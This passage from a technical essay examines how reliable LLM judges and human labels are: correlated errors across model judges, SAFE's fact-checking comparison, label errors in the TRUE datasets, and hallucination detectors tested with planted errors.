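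Shared errors limit what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

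effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%). When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. However, differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

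Factual claims show the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on five datasets of true and false claims. If two judges have miss rates m1 and m2, and their misses have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

Two judges with miss rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' yes-or-no answers, the formula gives 2.1%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker judge also misses every false claim that the better judge misses.

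Pairing models from different families helped little. Using probes on the models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that the error correlation was lower for pairs from different families (0.26) than for pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second judge learns far more from testing the pair than from knowing who made the models.

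Gorbett and colleagues also ran Dawid-Skene on the models' verdicts. The share of false claims that two judges both accept cannot exceed either judge's miss rate, so it should not exceed the lower of the two estimated miss rates if the estimates are accurate. For the models' yes-or-no answers, the measured share was higher than the lower estimate in 132 of 379 comparisons. In each of those, Dawid-Skene had underestimated at least one judge's miss rate, as it did in the three-judge example.

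The size of the correlation varies considerably with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o and Claude, but this was on forecasting questions, where a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models were almost never all wrong on multiple-choice questions, but were sometimes all wrong on open-ended maths, code and science questions, 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that even confident errors recur across providers more often than chance would predict.

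These measurements change the calculation for RewardBench 2. Suppose GPT-4o and Claude were equally accurate, their errors had Kohli's correlation of 0.39, and when both were wrong they made the same pick 60% of the time, as on Helm's four-option questions. An agreement rate of 70% would then mean that each picked the right answer only 73% of the time, and that the answer they agreed on was wrong in about 13% of the kept sets. The 0.39 and 60% figures come from other tasks, so 13% is not an estimate of the benchmark's error rate. But dropping 30% of the sets is equally consistent with error rates of 13% and 1.4% in the sets that remain.

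### Correcting for shared errors

Some newer methods try to model the dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, extend Dawid-Skene with a term for each pair of judges. Where r_k is judge k's label, their fullest model labels an item positive when

b_0 + Σ a_k·r_k + Σ b_jk·r_j·r_k ≥ 0

Here a_k is the weight of a judge's own vote, and b_jk is an adjustment applied when judges j and k both vote "yes". If two judges tend to accept the same false claims, a negative b_jk keeps their agreement from counting twice. The model learns these weights from the judges' votes alone. On about 1,100 news summaries, roughly half of them with invented factual errors, six judges combined in this way were 68% accurate, compared with 61% for a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent and 60% for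 a simple majority.

No such method can detect a mistake that every judge makes, because the labels look just like those for an easy claim that every judge got right. *AGORA* (2026) describes a newer method that needs far fewer items than Dawid-Skene to reach the same accuracy, but cautions that the method inherits any bias that all the judges share.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They gave each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two judges that accept both share a miss, meaning that they both accepted the same false claim. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then shows a shared miss rate of at least 6%. It doesn't detect the other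 4%, because at least one judge rejected the true claim and so didn't contradict itself. After correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of their shared misses, depending on the dataset. Judges that rarely contradict themselves could still share many errors that the check would not detect.

Human labels are the only general solution, and a small sample of them can reveal a large problem. In the three-judge example, the method estimated judge 1's accuracy at 92% when it was 82%. If people labelled 100 random claims and judge 1 matched them on 82, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 73% to 88%, which excludes the 92% estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small human-labelled set with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled, and limits how bad the judge's error rates can be. Kim and colleagues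 advise measuring a judge's errors against true labels separately for each model it evaluates, because a judge shares more errors with some models than with others.

Having people check 100 of the kept sets would also do much to settle the question about RewardBench 2. They would expect to find one or two sets with the wrong answer on top if the true rate is 1.4%, and about 13 if it is 13%. The 95% interval is 0.2% to 5% for 1 wrong set and 8% to 21% for 13, so the two do not overlap. The work would be slow, because the errors are subtle and often deep inside long answers. The checkers would also have to label all four answers in each set, since Claude did not check the three rejected ones individually.

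## SAFE and the TRUE datasets: re-checking cases where model and human disagree

Comparing a judge's labels with human labels can only settle how accurate the judge is if the human labels are right, and often some of them are wrong. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, so some researchers have a third party check the disputed items more carefully. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with a fact-checking system called SAFE, and found that SAFE was right about the disputed claims four times as often as the human labelers. This is good evidence that SAFE's labels were better than the human labels, but much weaker evidence of how accurate SAFE was overall, because the re-check left out every claim on which SAFE and the humans agreed.

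### How SAFE labels a claim

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Like later claim verifiers such as *VERISCORE*, it splits an answer into single facts and checks each against search results. Its language model, the now long outdated GPT-3.5, also rewrites each fact to make sense on its own and discards facts irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it runs five Google searches by default before choosing a label.

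According to the technology news site The Decoder, SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators. But it is slow. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured about 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer when SAFE's steps ran one after another.

### 72% agreement and 100 disputes

The DeepMind team compared SAFE's labels with existing human labels for 16,011 facts. The two matched on 72% of them, as The Decoder reports. The team then examined 100 of the facts on which the labels differed. SAFE's label was correct for 76 and the human label for 19. Both were wrong for the other 5, which was possible because there were three labels: supported, not supported and irrelevant.

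The human labels came from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Three AI systems wrote short biographies, and freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. SAFE could search the whole web, so the freelancers could label a true fact missing from Wikipedia "not supported" while SAFE labelled it "supported", even if both applied their own criteria correctly.

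The agreement between freelancers suggests that this happened often. Two freelancers labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system had written the text. But if the humans were wrong in 81 of 100 disputes, and 28% of all facts were disputed, they were wrong on at least 22.7% of all facts. Two people who each made that many errors independently would agree on no more than about 65% of the facts. The freelancers must therefore have shared most of their errors, as one would expect if the errors came from a common rule rather than carelessness.

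To show the effect of such a rule, Zhao and colleagues cite a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. They found that the automatic version of FActScore, which checks facts against a single Wikipedia page, agreed on only 70% of facts with annotators who could search the whole web.

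### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

The DeepMind paper described the result as superhuman rating performance. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes an objection from Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims. He suggested that "superhuman" might mean only better than "an underpaid crowd worker", and compared this to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. A fuller version of his post on the news site ForkLog shows that he was relying on a quick read and couldn't find out much about the human annotators.

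Marcus was right that the comparison did not involve professional fact-checkers who could choose their sources. Low pay is a less convincing explanation for the freelancers' errors, given their hourly rate and how often they agreed with each other. The bigger problem is that they could use only one encyclopedia, while SAFE had a search engine. A fair test of the "superhuman" claim would give skilled people the same web access and enough time to use it.

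### What the re-check leaves out

Let d be the share of facts on which the judge and the humans disagree, e_d the judge's error rate on those facts, and e_a its error rate on the rest. Then

total error = d·e_d + (1 − d)·e_a

For SAFE, d is 0.28 and e_d is 0.24, so disputed facts contribute 6.7 percentage points of error. The re-check does not measure e_a. If 5% of the agreed labels are wrong, they add 3.6 points, for a total of 10.3%. The table shows totals for other values of e_a. The human column counts the 19 disputes the humans won as correct and the remaining 81 as wrong.

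| Agreed labels that are wrong | SAFE's total error | Humans' total error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 22.7% | 16.0 points |
| 5% | 10.3% | 26.3% | 16.0 points |
| 10% | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.0 points |
| 20% | 21.1% | 37.1% | 16.0 points |

The difference stays the same because an error on an agreed fact counts equally against both labellers. Re-checking disputes is therefore a sound way to find out which of two labellers is more accurate, provided the re-check uses the right criterion. But a developer can't use it to estimate how many wrong labels will end up in a dataset. OpenAI's check of its GPT-5 grader has the same limitation because it also covered only disagreements.

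Even the 6.7 points are uncertain, because they are based on 100 facts. The 95% Wilson interval for 24 errors out of 100 runs from 16.7% to 33.2%, so disputed facts could contribute from 4.7 to 9.3 points.

A later study by Zhao and colleagues checked SAFE on both agreed and disputed facts. It used 18 biographies written by three newer models, containing 786 facts in total. Three university students labelled every fact with full internet access, after 40 minutes of training and a practice round. SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84.5% of facts. Treating that verdict as the truth gives an error rate of 15.5%, with a Wilson interval of 13% to 18%. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the facts come from only 18 texts.

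If SAFE had the same 15.5% error rate on DeepMind's data, about 12% of the agreed labels there would have to be wrong. The texts differ, so 12% is not an estimate of e_a, but it makes 5% look rather optimistic. But the students also made mistakes. All three agreed on 685 of the 786 facts. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the disagreements, they attributed only 24% to annotation mistakes and most of the others to ambiguous claims or differences in strictness. For example, the students disagreed about whether a pharaoh who defended Egypt had "established the stability of Egypt".

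Both of the SAFE errors that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail are false alarms. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the short search snippets didn't say so. It also rejected the claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, after retrieving a snippet that gave the film's total for all awards as "75 wins & 50 nominations". Zhao and colleagues' own system, BAFE, checks a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only if the page doesn't support the claim. BAFE matched the students on 89.3% of facts at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. Checking a second source when the first doesn't support a claim should reduce false alarms but could add misses, and a single agreement figure doesn't show the size of either effect.

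### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. They often use a third test to settle the disagreements, a practice called discrepant resolution. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong. When applying the best available test to everyone is impractical, the guidance suggests applying it to all the disputed cases and a random sample of the agreed ones, or to a random sample of all cases.

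*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows how to do the calculation, using an invented example of 3,000 patient samples. The example applies equally to claims if the judge replaces the new test, the human label replaces the old test, and a positive result means "true". A perfect third check examines 200 items from each of the four combinations of judge and human label.

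| Judge's label | Human label | Items | Share of re-checked items that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1,800 | 95% |
| True | False | 600 | 40% |
| False | True | 200 | 15% |
| False | False | 400 | 15% |

Multiplying each group's size by the share in the last column gives the estimated number of true claims in that group. The estimates are 1,710, 240, 30 and 60, which total 2,040. The judge labelled 1,950 of these claims true, so its sensitivity is 95.6% and its false-alarm rate is 4.4%.

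Measured against the human labels alone, the judge's estimated sensitivity would have been 90%. Re-checking only the disputes would have raised the estimate to 98.6%, because the 1,800 items that both sides labelled true and the 400 that both labelled false would be assumed correct. The estimated false-alarm rate would then be 1.4%, about a third of the real rate. Hawkins and colleagues prove that resolving only the disputes always raises the estimated sensitivity, though the new estimate may be closer to the true value or further from it than the original.

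The 800 re-checks in this example estimate sensitivity about as precisely as 1,450 re-checks of randomly chosen items would. Dividing the items into groups helps less when estimating SAFE's overall error rate. Suppose the team could do 300 re-checks and 5% of the agreed labels were wrong. The most precise plan would re-check about 170 agreed facts and 130 disputed ones, and would estimate the total error to within about 3.1 points. The agreed facts get more re-checks, even though their labels are more reliable, because there are so many more of them. A random sample of 300 from the whole dataset would estimate the total error to within about 3.4 points. Either plan is far more informative than re-checking only disputed facts, which would leave e_a unknown.

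### Errors in the TRUE datasets

SAFE's human labels were "wrong" partly because the freelancers followed a different rule. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024; published at the EMNLP conference in 2025) studies human errors with the rule held fixed. It examines TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for testing whether a text is consistent with a supplied source. Labelling requires no search, and facts outside the source don't count. Here, a false alarm is a consistent text labelled inconsistent, and a miss is an inconsistent text labelled consistent.

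The researchers took 160 examples from each of four datasets, which cover news summaries (MNBM), dialogue (BEGIN), claims about Wikipedia passages (VitaminC) and paraphrases (PAWS). They ran GPT-4 and PaLM2, an older Google model, with four prompts each and averaged the probabilities for each of the two labels. The label with the higher average became the ensemble's verdict, and that average was its confidence.

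Whenever the verdict differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors re-checked the example independently. They saw neither label, which matters because they had an interest in the outcome. At first they agreed on 75.7% of examples (κ = 0.49), and after discussing their differences they agreed on 93.2% (κ = 0.85). Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one author had found a flaw that the other had overlooked.

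| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with original label | Original label wrong | Share of disputes the ensemble won |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The percentages imply 182 disputes among the 640 examples. The experts sided with the ensemble in 84 and with the original labels in 98, so the ensemble, unlike SAFE, was on the losing side slightly more often than not. (The experts' agreement figures cover 222 examples, so the paper's counts do not match exactly.) The difference of 14 could easily be due to chance, and the two sets of labels were about equally accurate overall.

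Some of the mistakes are obvious. In one BEGIN example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the text says "She is the nominee in 2016," but the original label was "inconsistent". In a PAWS example, the paraphrase turned a man's twin into his "twin father", but the original label was "consistent".

Other figures in the paper let us calculate each error rate separately. Roughly 49 of the 84 wrong labels (about 58%) were false alarms. The original human labels, which were commonly used to test models, therefore had a false-alarm rate of about 20% and a miss rate of about 9%, for a Youden's J of 0.71.

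These figures all assume that a label was right whenever the ensemble agreed with it, so the error rates of 6% to 21% are likely too low for the sampled examples. Nahum and colleagues also give cautious lower bounds for the full datasets, from 3.0% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN, but these account only for sampling error. If 5% of the 458 labels the ensemble agreed with were also wrong, the overall error rate of the original labels would rise from 13.1% to 16.7%.

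### Using the model's confidence

The more confident the ensemble was when it disagreed with an original label, the more likely that label tended to be wrong. When its confidence exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the original labels it contradicted were wrong. Each of four models tested separately showed the same general trend, though it was weaker for Mistral, a small open model.

This matters for repairing training data, where asking experts about every dispute may cost too much. A developer could instead switch the disputed labels automatically. If a share w of them are wrong, switching n labels changes the number of errors by

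n·(1 − 2w)

Switching therefore helps only if w is above one half. In the 640 test examples, switching all 182 disputed labels would correct 84 errors and create 98 new ones. Switching only those with confidence above 95% would correct at least two labels for each one it made wrong. A developer could also delete the disputed examples, which creates no new errors but leaves less data.

Nahum and colleagues tested both deleting examples and switching their labels, using separate training examples from the same four datasets. They trained two versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, with five random seeds and scored them on the re-checked test set. With a high enough confidence threshold, both methods beat training on the original labels by up to 4%, and switching labels worked better than deleting examples. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen examples did not bring this benefit,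 so the improvement came from finding the right labels to change.

### Why the models' scores rose

Nahum and colleagues also compared nine models' scores before and after the corrections. They mainly used AUROC, which here measures how reliably a model rates consistent texts above inconsistent ones.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
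| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4th, unchanged |
| DeBERTa, previously trained on similar tasks | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| DeBERTa, standard version | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

The paper's headline figure of up to 15% is the relative increase from 0.81 to 0.93, not a gain of 15 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose by ten points, from 73% to 83%.

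The method partly determined the direction of the change. Experts reviewed only examples on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, so corrections could raise its measured accuracy but not lower it. The ensemble's implied accuracy rises from 72% to 85%. If 5% of the labels it agreed with were wrong, the true figure would be 81%, still well above 72%. GPT-4 and PaLM2 made up the ensemble, so their scores probably have some of the same upward bias. Other models that make similar mistakes may also have benefited.

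The fall of the standard DeBERTa model is more instructive. It was trained on the original labels, which tended to mark consistent texts as inconsistent, and it had apparently learned the same bias. On the mislabelled examples, 58% of the texts were consistent, but DeBERTa labelled only 36% of them that way. This bias raised its score as long as the test labels contained the same kind of error as the training labels. A developer choosing a hallucination detector by its score on the original labels would have preferred DeBERTa to GPT-4.

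### What agreement with weaker labels means

A perfect judge disagrees with human labels wherever they are wrong, so its agreement with the humans can't exceed their accuracy. In DeepMind's comparison, that limit was 77% if every label SAFE and the humans agreed on was right, and 74% if 5% of those labels were wrong. SAFE's 72% agreement was therefore close to what a perfect judge would have scored, though it looks poor by itself. A judge that relied on Wikipedia as the freelancers did could have scored higher than a perfect one by repeating their errors.

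A model's agreement with human labels means almost nothing if the labels are poor enough. Nahum and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the TRUE examples, with three workers per example. The workers agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance (κ = 0.07), even after the researchers had rejected about half of the submissions. When all three workers labeled a text consistent, both the original and corrected labels were "inconsistent" 38% of the time, so a model that closely matched these workers would have been a bad judge. Labels can be wrong even when annotators agree more often. BEGIN's original annotators had a respectable agreement score of 0.7, but about a fifth of the sampled labels were wrong. Errors in human labels can equally distort tests of whether a model can replace human annotators.

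A developer who knows roughly how often the humans are wrong can allow for it. Let D be the share of items on which judge and humans disagree, and h the humans' error rate. With two possible labels and independent errors,

judge's error rate = (D − h) / (1 − 2h)

If D is 20%, h is 13%, and human and judge errors are independent, the judge is wrong on about 9.5% of items, less than half the raw disagreement rate. But the same ambiguous sentence or false source may well mislead both people and models. Without assuming independence, the judge's error rate could be anywhere from D − h to D + h, or 7% to 33%. It is 7% if every human error is among the disputed items and the judge is right about each one. It is 33% if every human error is among the agreed items, where the judge has made the same mistake and a re-check of disputes would not find it.

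## Labels for hallucination detectors, tested with planted errors

Comparing a judge with human labellers can't reveal a false claim that both accept. To find such misses, researchers can plant errors by changing some facts in a text they trust, then count how many the judge catches. Obeso and colleagues tested the labels for their hallucination detectors this way. Their judge failed to extract about a fifth of the planted errors from the text, but it correctly labelled all those it did extract. It also rejected about one in six of the unchanged facts it extracted.

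### Labelling names, dates and citations

The detectors flag errors while a model is still writing, so they need labels attached to particular words. Tools such as SAFE rewrite an answer as separate claims, so their labels are no longer attached to the answer's original words. Obeso and colleagues therefore labelled entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. They had open models write long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 copied out each entity word for word, searched the web for it, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

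They asked Claude to overlook small technicalities, find "things that the model has clearly bullshitted", and choose "Insufficient Information" for obscure details it could not confirm. An entity had to be both real and correct in its context. When the things named were real but the relation between them was wrong, Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase, such as one blaming Senator Henry Jackson for the Senate's failure to ratify an agreement.

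The detectors are probes that use a model's activations to estimate the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) belongs to a hallucinated entity. A stronger version also makes small trainable changes to the model. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the stronger version reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for an established method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. Claude's labels served as both the training data and the answer key for this comparison, so errors in the labels affect both the detectors and the measured scores.

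Claude sometimes labelled text that was not in the answer. In the paper's example, it might flag a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners when the answer never mentions Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues discarded every span that did not match the answer exactly. This removes invented spans, but a real span can still have the wrong label.

The human check described earlier, which found 84% agreement, covers that possibility only roughly. The annotator could not see Claude's labels but reviewed only entities that Claude had extracted, so the check could not find errors that Claude had skipped.

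### The 904 planted errors

For the planted-error test, Obeso and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and had a language model rephrase them as conversation, so that Claude could not rely on memory of the article. A model then changed details such as dates, numbers and the sources of quotations, and the researchers tracked the location of each change. The 100 finished texts contained 904 planted errors.

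| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled supported | Never extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 729 (80.6%) | 0 | 175 (19.4%) |
| Unchanged spans that Claude extracted | 15.8% | 84.2% | – |

The miss rate is therefore 0% for extracted errors and 19.4% for all planted errors. Claude never checked the 175 missed errors because they were not extracted. Better search results would not have helped it catch any of them, but a second extraction pass might have.

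All 729 extracted errors were labeled correctly, so the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate on extracted errors runs from 0% to 0.5%. The interval for the share of all planted errors caught runs from 78% to 83%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the errors come from only 100 texts.

Obeso and colleagues describe the 100% figure as "precision on hallucinations", which is easy to misread. It means that every extracted error got the label "hallucinated". It does not mean that every "hallucinated" label was right, because some of those labels belong to true entities. With no misses and a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, the formula from the first section becomes

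share of "hallucinated" labels that are right = (1 − θ) / [(1 − θ) + 0.158·θ]

where θ is the share of extracted spans that are true.

| Extracted spans that are false | Spans labelled hallucinated | "Hallucinated" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 41% |
| 20% | 33% | 61% |
| 30% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 58% | 86% |

If a fifth of the extracted spans are false, nearly four in ten of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong, but every "supported" label would be right. Adding a 10% miss rate would lower the share of correct "hallucinated" labels only slightly, from the 61% in the table to 59%, and 97% of the "supported" labels would still be right.

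We can't tell from the human check which row applies. Overall accuracy would be 87% if a fifth of the spans were false and 92% if half were, and the human check's interval, 71% to 92%, includes both.

### Are planted errors easier to find?

Obeso and colleagues warn that their test may overestimate accuracy on real answers, because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models make up. If the date of a well-documented event is wrong, a search will find a page that contradicts it. When a model wrongly connects two real people, a search will find pages about both of them, and the judge has to detect that nothing there supports the connection. False alarms may also be more common on real answers, because these contain true details more obscure than those on Wikipedia.

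A planted error can also contradict the true text around it. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference answers to test automatic measures of factuality. One altered answer has the Declaration of Independence adopted on August 5, 1776, but still has Congress voting for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could spot the contradiction without knowing any American history. When a model invents a story, the details often fit together, so a judge may have no such contradiction to find.

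The same example shows why some apparent false alarms may be correct. Moving the date to August made the words "two days earlier" false, although nobody had changed them. Flagging those words would be correct, but a test that treats all unchanged text as true would count it as a false alarm. Obeso and colleagues don't say how many of their false alarms were of this kind. The rephrasing step could also have introduced errors, though they saw no sign of it.

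Planted errors may also differ depending on whether a person or a model writes them. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, every error in BUMP, a set of 889 altered news summaries, was written by hand because model-written errors were systematically different. Gharsallah and colleagues used a model to plant theirs, so they compared its work with a human expert's. Two evaluators judged the versions without knowing which was which, and in 82.5% of 80 comparisons neither version came out ahead. But the expert was also planting errors, so this comparison can't show whether either version resembles the mistakes models make unprompted. Gemma 3's trivia results, described earlier, suggest that planted errors differ from those mistakes, since the model was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by researchers than its own.

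### Do factuality scores follow the errors?

Planting errors in stages can test whether a judge notices that one answer is worse than another. Gharsallah and colleagues made five versions of the reference answer to each of 100 questions that people had typed into Google. The first was a faithful paraphrase. Each later version kept the errors of the one before and added more, until only about 20% of the selected facts remained. The researchers didn't change any fact that shared words with the question, to keep the answers on topic.

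The results first appeared in a workshop version, *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, which compares models that score a whole answer with two methods that split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. One of the two methods is part of RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit. The other uses a language model to split the answer and a small classifier to decide whether the reference supports each claim. A perfect measure's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the amount of error. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores and the amount of error follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures whether the scores put the answers in the right order.

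| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Direct score | five other open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.81 |
| Split into claims, small classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Split into claims, small classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Split into claims, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The two Llama rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same language model, which does better when it only splits the answer and leaves the checking to the classifier. These correlations are not error rates, since a measure that gave every answer half the right score would still correlate perfectly with the amount of error. RAGAS did better than such a measure. Its average score fell from about 1 to 0.2, close to the share of facts left intact.

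Judges can miss planted errors. Gharsallah and colleagues also describe FBI, a 2024 test with 2,400 altered answers, in which judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Comparing the answer with a reference helped there too. Claude may have done much better in the hallucinated-entities study largely because it checked one entity at a time with a search engine.

### Training a detector when some errors have no label

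The errors that Claude skipped create a problem for training. Obeso and colleagues treat all text outside the labelled spans as correct, so a probe that rightly flags a skipped error gets a penalty. Their training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, makes this penalty small:

loss = (1 − ω)·Σ w·BCE(y, p) + ω·Σ BCE(y_span, highest p in the span)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the labelled spans only. The label y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct, and p is the probe's probability of hallucination. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty of −ln(p) when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight w is 10 for tokens inside labelled spans and 1 for all others.

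Suppose the probe gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the training data treats the token as correct. In the first sum, the penalty is 23 if Claude labelled the token "Supported" but only 2.3 if Claude never extracted it. During training, ω also rises from 0 to 1, so by the end only the second sum counts and the skipped errors no longer affect the loss.

The second sum takes the highest probability in each span, which lets the probe concentrate on the part that is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, that may be only the last digits.

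The loss reduces the harm from missing labels but not from wrong ones. A true entity that Claude labelled "hallucinated" gets the full weight of 10 and stays in the second sum until the end. In the planted-error test, all the wrong labels on extracted spans were false alarms of this kind.

### What label errors do to a measured AUC

AUC compares pairs made up of one entity labelled hallucinated and one labelled supported. Let a be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right and b the share of "supported" labels that are right. Both labels are right in a·b of the pairs, and the detector ranks these correctly with a probability equal to its true AUC. Both are wrong in (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs, where a correct ranking counts as a mistake. In all other pairs the two entities are really of the same kind, so the result is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

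measured AUC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)·(true AUC − 0.5)

If label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores among entities with the same true label, they always pull the measured AUC toward 0.5, so a good detector looks worse than it is.

If a fifth of the extracted entities are false, as assumed before, then a = 0.61 and b = 1, and even a perfect detector would score only 0.81. But the best detector for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.90, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps more of the entities are false, though the share would have to be about 40% or higher. Or perhaps Claude raised fewer false alarms on real answers than on the planted-error texts.

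The third possibility is that the detector has learned some of Claude's mistakes, since it trained on Claude's labels. An obscure but true name might lead Claude to choose "Insufficient Information" and also produce activations that look like uncertainty. The detector would then flag a true name, and the evaluation would count that as correct. A detector that copied Claude perfectly would have a measured AUC of 1.0 even if some of Claude's labels were wrong. Label errors can therefore raise a measured AUC as well as lower it, and the formula can't correct for them unless someone knows how they relate to the detector's scores.

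Tests with other answer keys suggest that the detectors learned much more than Claude's labelling habits. The same detector reached 0.87 on maths problems with known answers, although its training included no maths. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions and stopped whenever a detector's score passed a threshold. Its wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to about 10%, but its right answers also fell, from 21% to about 10%, so Obeso and colleagues reasonably call the method impractical for now.

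The researchers tested the detectors only on labelled entities, so the measured scores also leave out errors that Claude never extracted. The best detector for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the entities labelled hallucinated while flagging 10% of those labelled supported. If those labels are right and Claude skipped a fifth of real errors, as it did with planted ones, the detector's true catch rate would be between 58% and 78%. The lower figure assumes that it caught none of the skipped errors, and the higher figure assumes that it caught them all.

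### Combining span labels into answer labels

Obeso and colleagues published their labels, so other researchers can reuse them, but any study that does so also takes on their errors. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used the labels to test detectors that judge a whole answer at once. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its labelled entities were "Not Supported".

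Such a rule turns small error rates for entities into larger ones for answers. The median answer from Llama-3.3-70B had 14 labelled entities, and two false alarms are enough to label it "hallucinated". If each true entity had an independent 15.8% chance of a false alarm, 67% of completely true answers of that length would get that label. Only 45% of all the test answers got it, so the real false-alarm rate must be lower, or the false alarms must be concentrated in fewer answers. One likely reason is that Fujikawa and Sato did not count "Insufficient Information" as an error. But even a 5% false-alarm rate would mislabel 15% of completely true answers of that length.

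Their own detector reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on these long answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 on short ones. Label errors may explain some of the difference, though long answers are also harder to judge.

### GPT-5 mini's labels for short answers

Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini compare each short answer with a reference answer. If it labeled an answer incorrect, they ran it again without the reference, and discarded the answer if GPT-5 mini now labeled it correct. They tested this procedure on 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that comes with human labels. The procedure discarded 147 answers, leaving 1,853.

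| | GPT-5 mini: correct | GPT-5 mini: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 897 | 83 |
| Human: incorrect | 4 | 869 |

GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of these answers. Its false-alarm rate was 8.5% and its miss rate 0.5%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.91. Like Claude's errors on extracted entities, its errors were nearly all false alarms, typically on answers that were right but hedged or incomplete.

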